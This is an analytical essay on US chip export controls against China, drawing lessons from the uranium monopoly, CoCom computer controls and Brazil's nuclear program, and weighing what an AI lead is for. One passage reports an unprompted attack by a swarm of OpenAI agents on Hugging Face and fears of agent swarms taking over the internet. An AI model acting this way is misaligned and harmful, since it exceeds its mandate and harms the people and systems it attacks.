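The United States tried to preserve a lead by denial long before the chip controls. In the 1940s, it and Britain bought up uranium ore to prolong the American nuclear monopoly. From 1949, it worked with its allies to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. These cases resemble the chip controls more closely than the NPT does, because the rival was a great power with its own scientists and factories, and the suppliers mainly hoped to slow it down.

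### The uranium monopoly

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), he also led an effort to control the world uranium ore market through a joint agency, the Combined Development Trust, partly to supply the project. He wanted a lasting advantage, and told the Secretary of War in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the country would be much safer if it "continues to lead" in atomic weapons.

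By December 1945, the Combined Development Trust's member countries and their partners controlled 97 percent of the uranium from countries then producing it. Groves (1945) reported this figure in a secret letter, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*, but warned that complete control was impossible. Looking ten years or more ahead, he estimated that Russia and Argentina had 65 percent of the large low-grade deposits that someone might develop regardless of cost. He thought Russia probably could not use its own ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

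The Soviet Union had no bomb yet, so the Trust was also delaying its first weapon. Groves expected the delay to be long but not permanent, though his public and private estimates of its length varied widely, as the historian Michael Gordin shows in *How Long Until Armageddon?*.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Estimate | Implied date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves, to the War Department | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952 to 1955 |
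| October 1945 | Groves, to the House of Representatives | 5 to 20 years, depending on effort and secrecy | 1950 to 1965 |
| November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 15 to 20 years if the work was completely secret | 1960 to 1965 |
| 1946 | Physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 5 years | 1951 |
| September 1948 | CIA | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest | 1950 to 1953 |

In June 1948, Groves told magazine readers that the Soviet Union would need at least a decade even if it had received the complete blueprints in 1945, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949.

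Moscow found ore partly because uranium is less rare than people had thought. Uranium had few industrial uses before the war, so nobody had searched for it thoroughly. Soviet prospectors then searched Central Asia, and the project also used German uranium. Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn*, as summarized in Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), puts 40 percent of the world's known reserves inside the Soviet Union. This is compatible with the Trust's figure of 97 percent because that figure covered only countries already producing uranium.

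Groves was largely right about the obstacles. Gordin finds that the uranium shortage and the state of Soviet heavy industry were among the main things that slowed the Soviet project. But Groves wrongly assumed that the Soviet government would treat the costs as an ordinary government would. Stalin in effect disregarded the costs of production, which was the exception Groves had mentioned in his letter. He could put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population, and he took factories from Central and Eastern Europe to supply the project. Groves also seems to have ignored the help that Soviet spies were getting from inside the American project.

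The uranium monopoly may have made its owners overconfident. Gordin observes that people with more access to secrets tended to expect a longer delay. Groves, unlike most other forecasters, knew about the Trust's control of uranium. He had good evidence that the Soviet Union was short of ore, but much less about how quickly it could find more.

It's hard to tell how much the Trust delayed the Soviet bomb. The Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima, and the Manhattan Project had taken three and a half. But Soviet physicists had started during the war and had stolen information, so they might have finished sooner without the shortage. Any time the Trust added to the American monopoly was far less than the 15 to 20 years Groves had suggested to the Senate.

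### CoCom and the aim of a gap

In 1949, the United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to coordinate their restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc. By the 1980s, its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept common lists of controlled weapons, nuclear items and dual-use goods, although CoCom was not based on a treaty.

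A panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the system in 1987. Its report, *Balancing the National Interest*, described CoCom's basic objective as "to deny or at least to delay" Soviet access to the latest technology that would help narrow the gap in military systems. The panel thought the West could keep its lead only if it also continued to innovate. CoCom's aim of preserving a lead was almost the same as that of the chip controls.

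CoCom also had trouble deciding which goods mattered. In *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel*, a chapter of the study, the panel imagined one official who would restrict only items that go directly into weapons and another who would restrict production lines because weapons makers need them. A third might even restrict subsidized grain, since the Soviet government could spend the savings on its military. The panel preferred to control only technologies with easily identified military uses, mainly because the allies could agree on those.

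The United States often sold the Soviet Union good computers but withheld the best ones. In 1975, the Soviet airline Aeroflot bought two American Univac 1106 computers to handle reservations for international flights. A few years later, the Carter administration refused to let Control Data sell Moscow a much more powerful machine, the Cyber 76, for weather forecasting. Time magazine reported that the company had offered to have its own technicians tend the computer, but Defense Department scientists still feared that the Soviet military would use it. The Pentagon was already using an earlier Control Data model to interpret satellite data and break codes.

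In the mid-1960s, Washington had also withheld a Control Data 6600 computer from France, an ally that wanted it for its nuclear weapons program. France had tested its first bomb in 1960, and the United States did not want to help it improve its arsenal. France exploded a hydrogen bomb in August 1968 anyway, so the refusal can't have delayed that step for very long. The refusal also encouraged the French government to start Plan Calcul, a program to build up a national computer industry.

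### Why the computer limits had to move

A fixed limit on performance becomes stricter as technology improves. Suppose the best computers double in speed every two years and a rival may buy machines a quarter as fast as the best. The rival can buy what the leader had four years ago. If the limit stays the same for four years, the permitted machines will be a sixteenth as fast as the best and eight years behind them.

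A limit that stays fixed for too long becomes impossible to enforce. In 1991, US agencies still treated any computer that could do 100 million calculations a second as a supercomputer and applied special controls to it. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) warned that experts expected desktop computers to pass that level the same year. Officials might then have to police tens of thousands of sites instead of a few hundred.

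CoCom had already removed many mass-market computer products, including most personal computers, from its list in June 1990. By then, Soviet buyers could legally get such computers from Taiwan or South Korea, which were not members. Prices had also fallen quickly. The subpanel compared two models of workstation, a powerful desktop computer, and found that a given computing speed cost less than a thirteenth as much in 1990 as in 1985.

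The subpanel wanted limits that would adjust without a new dispute each time. It suggested controlling only a fixed percentage of the world's most powerful computers, so that the limit would rise with the technology. It also suggested letting controls expire unless an agency objected, perhaps after two years for a product costing $4,000 or less and ten years for one costing at least $1 million. These proposals, which the main panel did not necessarily share, would have made something like the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned in 2022 nearly automatic.

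The subpanel made an exception for the equipment used to make computers and chips. It wanted the government to license each machine individually for as long as it lasted. A factory can use old equipment for many years, and a country that lacks the equipment has trouble building an industry of its own.

### What the Soviet Union obtained anyway

Much of the evidence on CoCom's effectiveness comes from a Soviet intelligence officer code-named Farewell, whose documents reached French intelligence in 1981. The study's chapter *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* describes a collection effort involving tens of thousands of people. From 1976 to 1980, Soviet officials recorded fully meeting more than 3,500 requests for Western equipment and documents, about half the total. The panel warned that these officials had reason to exaggerate their success.

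About 70 percent of the items Soviet agents acquired in the West were under some form of export control. The share was about the same in the early 1980s, although the West had tightened its controls. The share doesn't show how often the controls worked, because it leaves out everything the Soviet Union tried and failed to get. It may also be high because the Soviet Union sent its agents mainly after goods it couldn't buy openly.

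Other evidence suggests that the controls caused real difficulty. *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, another of the panel's chapters, cites intelligence estimates that the Soviet Union met only about a third of its requests in any one year and paid at least twice the market price for illegal dual-use goods. The panel concluded that the controls slowed Soviet buyers and raised their costs but rarely stopped them. It did not know whether the slower purchases had also delayed Soviet weapons.

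Smugglers exploited the number of companies and countries involved in ordinary trade. Richard Mueller, a West German, reportedly had more than 75 firms at one point, many of them fronts. In 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven American VAX computers, which were useful for designing chips, through South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but some equipment got through. The panel also worried about countries outside CoCom that were starting to produce advanced technology, such as India, Singapore and Brazil. BIS's November 2026 rule also singles out Singapore and Brazil.

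Some diversions mattered much more than others. The panel thought a few stolen chips would usually do the Soviet Union little good, because a country can't copy an advanced chip without the factories and skills to make it. But a few good machine tools could improve a whole industry. In 1983 and 1984, Japan's Toshiba Machine Company and Norway's Kongsberg supplied milling machines and controls that the Soviet Union used to mass-produce quieter ship propellers. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the new propellers made Soviet submarines substantially harder for the United States to find.

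This supports strict controls on chipmaking tools today. But the panel's relaxed view of stolen chips applies less well to AI, because a laboratory can benefit from an Nvidia chip without copying it. It can start training a model on a few thousand smuggled accelerators as soon as it connects them.

Export controls also did little to stop spying, and chip controls have the same weakness. The 1987 panel considered spying the most important way the Soviet Union obtained Western technology.

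### What the controls cost the United States

The best-known estimate of CoCom-era costs comes from Finan, a consultant to the 1987 panel. *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls* estimated that export controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985.

| Cost to the United States in 1985 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Lost sales to other Western countries | 5.9 |
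| Lost sales to the Soviet bloc and China | 1.4 |
| Administrative costs | 0.5 |
| Reduced research and development | 0.5 |
| Licenses denied | 0.5 |
| Lost profits, mainly of foreign affiliates | 0.5 |

Finan compared the American system with one in which every CoCom member had the same rules, not with free trade, so the $9.3 billion is mostly the cost of being stricter and slower than the allies. Foreign customers could avoid American paperwork by buying from Japan or Europe. He found that the costs were greatest for less sensitive goods, where controls also gave the smallest security benefit.

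The total could be too low or too high. Finan left out long-term effects, such as customers who never came back, and considered his estimate conservative. But the Congressional Research Service (2000) later pointed out that the economic cost of export controls is usually a fraction of the lost sales, presumably because workers and factories can often produce something else. The panel printed Finan's estimate but did not base its conclusions on it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* reported that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official whose office oversaw the controls, denounced the study.

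The benefits were even harder to estimate. A 1985 Defense Department study examined 79 rejected applications for especially important technology. It calculated that approving them could have saved the Soviet Union $6.6 billion to $13.3 billion over 13 years. The panel was skeptical, partly because the study did not examine whether the Soviet Union could have obtained the technology elsewhere or made good use of it.

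Lost sales matter more when a government wants to preserve a lead than when it wants to prevent a first weapon. A company that sells less may spend less on research, and the lead depends on that research. A centrifuge supplier that loses a sale doesn't bring the buyer closer to a bomb.

### How far behind Soviet computing was, and why

Western estimates of the Soviet lag in computing changed little over more than a decade. In the Carter years, experts cited by Time put it at 3 to 10 years, depending on the technology. The 1987 panel estimated 5 to 10 years for most dual-use technology. *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology* (Markoff, 1988) reported a similar figure for computing from another National Academies committee. The National Academies wrote in 1991 that the Soviet Union was still at least 5 to 10 years behind in most key technologies. These estimates are not fully independent,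 since seven members of the 1988 committee also served on the 1991 computer subpanel.

The history of 32-bit microprocessors, the chips at the center of many computers of the time, partly supports the range. American companies began producing them in 1984. Markoff reported that Soviet designers visiting the United States in 1988 were only just making prototypes and expected mass production to take another two years. On that schedule, they would have been about six years behind.

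The West's lead was smaller in weapons than in computers. The 1987 panel found that some Soviet equipment in the field was as modern as Western equipment, because the Soviet Union gave its military first claim on talent and resources and the United States was slow to buy new weapons. CoCom may therefore have helped preserve a large lead in computers without giving the West an equal lead in weapons, which mattered most to its members.

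The Soviet system probably explains much of the computer gap. Time magazine blamed bureaucracy, a lack of competition and a work climate that discouraged new ideas. The United States then had about 300,000 computers, three quarters of them in commercial use, while the Soviet Union had an estimated 22,000 in all. Carl Hammer of the American computer maker Sperry Univac thought Soviet engineers were nearly as good at designing computers but could not make advanced chips. They could fit at most 2,000 components on a chip, while American companies could fit 10,000 to 50,000.

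Buying or stealing more Western technology might not have helped the Soviet Union much. Its main line of computers, the Ryad, closely copied the IBM 360, which IBM had introduced in 1964. A country that copies a finished product is already behind when it starts, and its engineers get less practice at designing new ones. A National Academies panel suspected that reliance on old Western technology was widening the gap, and doubted that an influx of newer technology would close much of it as long as the West kept innovating.

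The effects of the controls are hard to separate from those of Soviet industry's own failings. The worst Soviet weakness was in manufacturing chips, and CoCom restricted the equipment needed to make them. With free access to it, Soviet factories might have made better chips, but they would still have had the same managers and the same lack of competition. The controls probably lengthened a lag that would have been long anyway, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

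China doesn't have the weaknesses that would probably have kept Soviet computing years behind even without CoCom. Its best AI models are only months behind American ones, although its chips are further behind. Several Chinese laboratories compete with one another, and their models are good enough that American businesses choose to use them.

An extra shipment of advanced computers might have done little for a Soviet industry that used its existing machines poorly, whereas a laboratory like DeepSeek could use more chips immediately. Refusing to sell chips to China should therefore have a larger immediate effect than refusing to sell computers to the Soviet Union did. But the effect may not last as long, because a country with capable engineers and a large commercial market is also more likely to develop substitutes.

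## What a lead is for and whether AI has a threshold like the first bomb

People who want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI usually give one or more of four reasons: a military and intelligence edge, economic gain, time to make AI safe, and a stronger negotiating position. Most independent estimates from 2026 put China four to eight months behind, a lead that may be enough for some of these purposes but not others. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, but asks which capabilities it has to lead in, by how much and for how long.

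### A military or economic edge

Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If he is right, even a short lead could be decisive. Bauschard asks how a slight advantage in models would turn into military domination, since a country's strength also depends on its factories, energy, logistics and allies.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how AI might suddenly produce a "superweapon", such as a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure or a means of locating nuclear submarines. A lead of a few months might then be decisive, if the leader could build and use the weapon before its rival could counter it. Without such a breakthrough, a lead of that length probably matters less than how well armed forces use the AI they have. The paper gives the example of tanks, which Britain introduced in World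 War I but Germany adopted more systematically in World War II.

Intelligence agencies could gain more from a short lead because they can use a newly discovered software flaw immediately. An agency whose models find such flaws six months before its rival's do could break into networks and might still have access after the rival catches up.

A much larger lead could be dangerous for the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than accept a large disadvantage. It could secretly corrupt the rival's training runs or, in an extreme case, bomb its data centers. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state might hesitate to attack because it feared retaliation, and it might not know how close its rival was to a breakthrough. Still, the risk of sabotage is a reason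 not to want a lead "as large as possible". Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, recently repeated that Biden-era phrase, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

In business, a lead of a few months helps most with work that older models can't do. Kumari cites data from Larridin, a company that measures AI use, showing that several Chinese models released in 2026 could handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks it tracked, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. American models were still better at the most complex tasks, so their makers can presumably charge more for that work, but those companies have little advantage in the rest.

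Chip controls could also bring an economic advantage that doesn't depend on having better models. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's economic power to depend on how many AI systems it can run as well as how capable they are. If two countries had the same model, the one with ten times as many chips could run roughly ten times as many copies, so the compute ratio would matter even if the time lag were zero.

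### Time to make AI safe

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes the most direct argument linking the American lead to safety. He wants companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, though not to stop training them. One reason is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors. Another is an incident in July 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on making AI systems behave as intended.

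According to Kumari, Amodei also says the lead over China limits how far American companies can slow down. If they slowed by more than the lead, Chinese projects could move ahead, which he considers a serious risk to national security. He supports tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against theft, partly because he thinks they could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

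Slowing down uses up the lead. Suppose the United States is a year away from some critical capability and China is eighteen months away. If China keeps to its schedule, the United States can delay by at most six months and still get there first. A lead of four to eight months is therefore too short for the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Controls that take three to five years to widen the lead would also come too late for the dangers he expects within a year.

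This calculation assumes that China would advance at the same speed whatever American companies did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that China might slow down if American companies did, because Chinese laboratories learn so much from American ones. It estimates that China is about 6 to 7 months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American advances.

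The estimate starts from work by the Institute for Progress, which finds that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. This should put them about 13 months ahead, close to the 12 months that the time-lag formula gives if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. The institute thinks distillation cuts that lead by about half, but it had little evidence for estimating this effect.

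If China does depend on American models this much, American companies could slow down for longer than the size of their lead suggests. ChinaTalk considers two ways of doing so:

- Companies could hold each new model back for another six months. Chinese laboratories would then have to wait six months longer for models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. This would give companies more time for testing, but it wouldn't slow the development of more capable models.
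- Companies could limit the compute they use, or limit how much AI research they let AI do. This would slow development itself. ChinaTalk expects it to cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it.

The Manhattan Project gives some reason to doubt that a leader in AI will have much time to spare. Soviet spies penetrated the project, and Hatz describes a study of it by Toby Ord. Ord argues that even an AI project with wartime security would leak its key ideas, so rivals would stay close behind and the leader would have little time for safety work at the end. He concludes that researchers shouldn't put off that work until powerful AI is near.

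A lead can also give other people time to prepare. Hendrycks and colleagues note that programs such as the Chrome browser get frequent updates, while the software in power grids and water systems can go unpatched for years or decades. If American models can find flaws six months before Chinese models can, that may be enough time to fix a browser but not a power grid.

### A stronger hand in negotiations

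Anthropic argues that a lead would let democracies set the terms on which the world uses AI. According to *Anthropic*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, the company thinks stricter enforcement of chip controls could help the United States keep a lead of up to two years by the end of the decade. If the United States and its allies are still ahead in 2028, Anthropic expects them to be able to shape global standards and safety practices.

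In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". In his first essay, he proposed agreements ranging from bans on certain dangerous uses to limits on how fast AI may improve itself. According to Kumari, Amodei thinks any agreement would need strong verification, or would have to be narrow enough that breaking it gave neither side an overwhelming military advantage.

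But a lead can also make a rival less willing to agree. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They think the NPT became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other. If they are right, even a monopoly may not persuade a rival to accept limits, and a lead of a few months is much weaker than a monopoly.

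NDTV reports that Washington has become cautious about measures against Chinese AI because China could restrict rare earths, which are used in missiles and drones.

### Whether AI has a threshold

Amodei has also compared AI chip sales approved by the White House to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Newsmax's *Trump Knows Confidence, Not Panic Will Win AI Race* (2026) replies that "Chips are not bombs" but tools of economic scale and influence. North Korea already has nuclear weapons, so even taken literally, Amodei's comparison describes adding to an existing arsenal rather than supplying a first weapon.

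In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz reject the whole comparison with nonproliferation. They argue that nuclear weapons have a binary strategic value, because a state either has them or doesn't, and even the oldest and crudest bomb matters enormously. In their view, the value of AI is continuous, like that of aircraft carriers or combustion engines, and depends on how well a system performs rather than on whether a country has one.

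A working bomb of 1960s design could still destroy a city, so its owner can still deter an attack. GPT-4 was the best AI model in the world in early 2023, but a country that had nothing better in late 2026 would get little advantage from it over countries with newer models. If AI's value rises continuously with capability, a rival that gets a model late is worse off for the delay, even though it eventually has the model. Kahn and Horowitz therefore think export controls can delay competitors from catching up, but they don't expect the controls to stop AI from spreading.

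Kahn and Horowitz allow for one possible exception, which is that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but Kahn and Horowitz consider the concept ambiguous and unproven. Amodei's claim that AI is starting to improve itself makes the exception more important than it seemed when they wrote in June 2025. It doesn't show that the advantage would last, though, and the American nuclear monopoly ended after four years.

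This threshold would also differ from the first bomb because a first bomb can help protect the tenth state that gets one as well as the first, while only one state could have a lasting first-mover advantage. A government that believed in such an advantage would have a strong reason to preserve even a few months' lead. Preventing acquisition would then mean reaching superintelligence first and using the advantage to keep others from reaching it.

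### Keeping AI from rogue actors and competing with China

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept the nuclear comparison that Kahn and Horowitz reject. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need licenses that identify the chips and the recipient, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where they should be. Chips could also estimate their location from signal delays and switch off in an unauthorized country.

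These measures are meant to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors, by which Hendrycks and colleagues mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. Hendrycks told the Daily Caller News Foundation that this part of the strategy "is not about restricting access to other superpowers", and that the United States might even coordinate with China on it. He and his coauthors hope that China will guard its own chips too, since neither country gains if terrorists get them.

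Competition with China is a separate part of the strategy and relies much less on denial. The strategy calls for the United States to make more chips at home in case China invades Taiwan, attract foreign scientists, and use AI more in its armed forces. It advises great powers not to try to be the only state with capable AI.

The same controls could serve both aims. As one example of poor enforcement, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a buyer in Singapore who illegally sends chips to China. But the aims lead to different decisions about who should get a license. A government worried only about terrorists could license sales to a Chinese laboratory that guarded its chips and models well, while a government trying to preserve a lead would have to refuse, because a well-run Chinese laboratory is the kind of rival it wants to slow.

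Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agreement closer to the NPT. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and only countries that passed could import the best chips. China could in principle qualify. "Chips for Peace", a proposal in Hatz's review, likewise combines domestic regulation and shared benefits with restrictions on states that don't take part.

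Hatz sorts the works in her review by the problem they address: the early development of a powerful technology, strategy between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Preserving a lead and preventing acquisition can both fall under strategy between states, so a reader looking for nuclear lessons has to check which aim a proposal serves. Hatz finds that the nuclear analogy can also provide concepts, such as deterrence, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The analogy can serve both of these purposes even if AI has no threshold like the first bomb.

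Conditions on sales would be harder to enforce for chips than for nuclear fuel. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that a country can run a power reactor on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, but that AI has no such clear line between civil and military use. The same chips can train a model for customer service or for cyberattacks, so an inspector would have to know how the chips were being used as well as where they were.

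### Dangerous capabilities at a fixed level

AI's value to a competing state may rise continuously with capability, but some of its dangers may begin at a roughly fixed level. If a model can guide an amateur through making a deadly virus, it remains dangerous after better models appear, and nobody can recall its weights once they are public. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists.

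A rival a few months behind will still reach a fixed level of ability. In April 2026, a model became the first to complete a simulated network attack designed by Britain's AI Security Institute. That is a definite level that other models can reach, though it doesn't prove that the model could break into a well-defended company. If leading open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind in cyber, one of them would reach the same level between August and November 2026. Kimi K3, released in July, was still well short of it. Even if its successors take a year, the controls will have delayed the capability without preventing it.

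Denial can last much longer against a small group, provided that nobody publishes a dangerous model. Suppose a terrorist group has a thousandth of the compute that a leading laboratory used to train such a model. Egan estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed about every eight months, so the group would have to wait for about ten halvings, or nearly seven years, even if it learned of every improvement immediately. But if a Chinese laboratory matched the model after six months and released the weights, the group could have it then, and would need only enough chips to run it.

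American companies could cause the same problem by releasing their weights. But the chip controls may give Chinese laboratories an extra reason to release theirs, because users who run a model on their own chips don't take up the laboratory's scarce ones. If so, controls that helped preserve the American lead would also help dangerous capabilities spread.

Regulators also have to decide which models to examine. Belfield explains that governments often use a threshold of 10^26 calculations in training, because they can't be sure what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They intend to raise this threshold over time so that it covers only the few most advanced models. A rising threshold makes sense for watching the leaders, but it could miss a danger that appears at a fixed level of capability, since developers need less compute each year to reach that level.

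A government can therefore succeed at one aim and fail at the other. If the best American models stay six months ahead while a Chinese laboratory publishes one that can help terrorists make a virus, the United States has preserved its lead but failed to prevent acquisition. If both countries reach that capability on the same day and keep the weights secure, the United States has lost its lead, but terrorists still don't have either model.

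## How long each kind of denial has to last

Nuclear suppliers have to maintain their controls indefinitely, because it would be as much a failure for a state to get its first weapon in 2060 as in 2030. But a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival needs its lead for some purpose, so it should be able to say when it can lift its controls.

### How a delay becomes permanent

Suppliers can ease nuclear controls on a state only once it no longer wants nuclear weapons. Brazil gave up that goal after suppliers had delayed its program but failed to stop it.

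In 1975, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil power reactors together with enrichment and reprocessing plants, a deal the United States opposed. Brazil never got a working reprocessing plant from the deal, and the German enrichment method proved impractical. Brazil's military government then started a secret program outside safeguards. In 1987, President José Sarney announced that Brazilian scientists had learned to enrich uranium, twelve years after the country first tried to buy a plant.

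By then Brazil had less reason to want a weapon. Its generals had handed power to civilians in 1985, two years after Argentina's did, and the two countries were settling their rivalry. Their presidents visited each other's formerly secret enrichment plants. In 1990, Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a deep shaft that the military had apparently dug for a nuclear test. The next year, Brazil and Argentina set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear material and agreed to full IAEA safeguards. Brazil joined the NPT in 1998.

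Brazil still enriches uranium for reactor fuel, so it is technically much closer to a bomb than it was in 1975. But the delay may have mattered, because if the generals had received a working enrichment plant by 1980, they might have had bomb material before they left office. The civilian government would then have had to give up a weapon rather than the option of building one. During the extra years that denial provided, civilian rule and the settlement with Argentina removed Brazil's reasons for building a bomb, though a future government could still decide to build one.

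The NPT once had a time limit. Article X required the treaty's members to meet 25 years after it entered into force and extend it either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely, without a vote. At the same conference they adopted a stronger process for reviewing the treaty every five years, disarmament goals that included a ban on nuclear tests, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

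A fixed period would have given every hedging state a date to plan for. It could have built enrichment plants under safeguards, complied until the treaty lapsed, and then made a weapon without violating it. The 1995 decision removed that date, but a member can still leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The decision also didn't oblige anyone to keep refusing to sell enrichment plants. Supplier governments have to maintain that policy themselves, even though, as Kemp found, the technical barrier to building a basic centrifuge has worn away.

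### When chip denial could end

Kahn and Horowitz argue in AI Frontiers that export controls only buy time. If so, a government has to decide how to use that time, for instance to invest in extending its lead or to capture more of the market.

The best outcome for the United States would be to use its lead to reach a capability so decisive that it no longer matters when China catches up. But such a capability may not exist, and American officials might not recognize it if it did. They would also have to use it before China had it too, or the controls would only have postponed the problem.

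Denial could also end because China becomes self-sufficient, whether or not the United States has achieved anything in the meantime. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports the controls but concludes that they "can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop" them. A self-sufficient China would still be behind if its chips were fewer or worse, but the United States could no longer widen the gap by refusing to sell.

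The controls could lose much of their effect even earlier if chips became less important. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the view of chips as a permanent chokepoint outdated, partly because developers can improve models through better algorithms. Chinese companies' reactions to the November 2026 rule suggest this hasn't happened yet. Moonshot warned that losing overseas computing power could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*.

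Finally, the two governments could agree on limits to AI development. The United States might relax its controls in return, or keep some to enforce the agreement. But it can trade access to chips for concessions only while China lacks good substitutes for them.

### How the answer depends on forecasts of AI progress

Some people at AI companies expect AI to take over much of AI research within a few years. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in The Decoder in May 2026 that there was a roughly 60 percent chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

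The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date, but for a different event. The median expert it surveyed expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey defined this as AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of the field in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could automate its own research long before then, so both forecasts could be right. Officials would still have to decide which event the lead has to last until.

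If the decisive event comes between 2027 and 2030, the controls need to work for one to four years. Restrictions on finished chips, rented computing power and smuggling then matter most, because they affect what Chinese laboratories can do now. A Chinese chip factory that opens in 2032 would be too late to change the outcome. The United States could accept controls that encourage China to build such a factory, as long as they held China back in the meantime.

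If the decisive event comes around 2050, the controls have to work for more than two decades. The Soviet Union long remained years behind in computing, but largely because of failings in its own industry that China doesn't share. An American government that expects this timeline should care more about chipmaking tools, its own research and the revenue that pays for that research. It might even sell China some good chips if that slowed the growth of a Chinese rival to Nvidia.

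A similar dispute over timing arose when the controls began. Critics said the United States was using up its leverage too early, since the compute needed for a large training run was doubling about every ten months and denial would hurt more later. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, replied that nobody could reliably forecast when leverage would peak, because researchers were looking for methods that needed less compute and China might hide its progress. This is a good reason not to wait for a perfect moment, but it doesn't show how long leverage will last once a government starts using it.

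### How long a gap in compute lasts

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that a leader has ten times as much compute as its rival, and that the rival's compute grows 1.5 times as fast each year. If the leader's compute doubles in a year, for example, the rival's triples. The compute ratio then falls by a factor of 1.5 every year, and the gap closes after T years, when 1.5^T = 10:

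T = ln 10 / ln 1.5 ≈ 5.7 years

The result depends heavily on the difference in growth.

| Rival's yearly growth factor divided by the leader's | Compute ratio after 2 years | Compute ratio after 4 years | Years until the gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.3 | 6.8 | 24 |
| 1.25 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.6 (rival ahead) | 3.3 |

In every row, the leader still has at least 2.5 times as much compute as the rival after two years. The lead lasts from 2026 to 2050 only if the rival's growth factor is no more than about 10 percent higher than the leader's.

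The calculation also shows why controls on tools matter more in a long contest. With a relative growth factor of 1.5, halving the rival's compute once would raise the ratio from 10 to 20 and delay the closing of the gap by 1.7 years. Reducing the growth factor to 1.25 instead would delay it by 4.6 years. If the rival's compute grows no faster than the leader's, the gap never closes.

### Chinese chip production in late 2026

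Chinese companies now supply most of the accelerators sold in China. The research firm IDC put their share at about 64 percent in the first half of 2026, up from 41 percent in 2025, according to World Journal's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%*. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in those six months, compared with 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent to 678,000.

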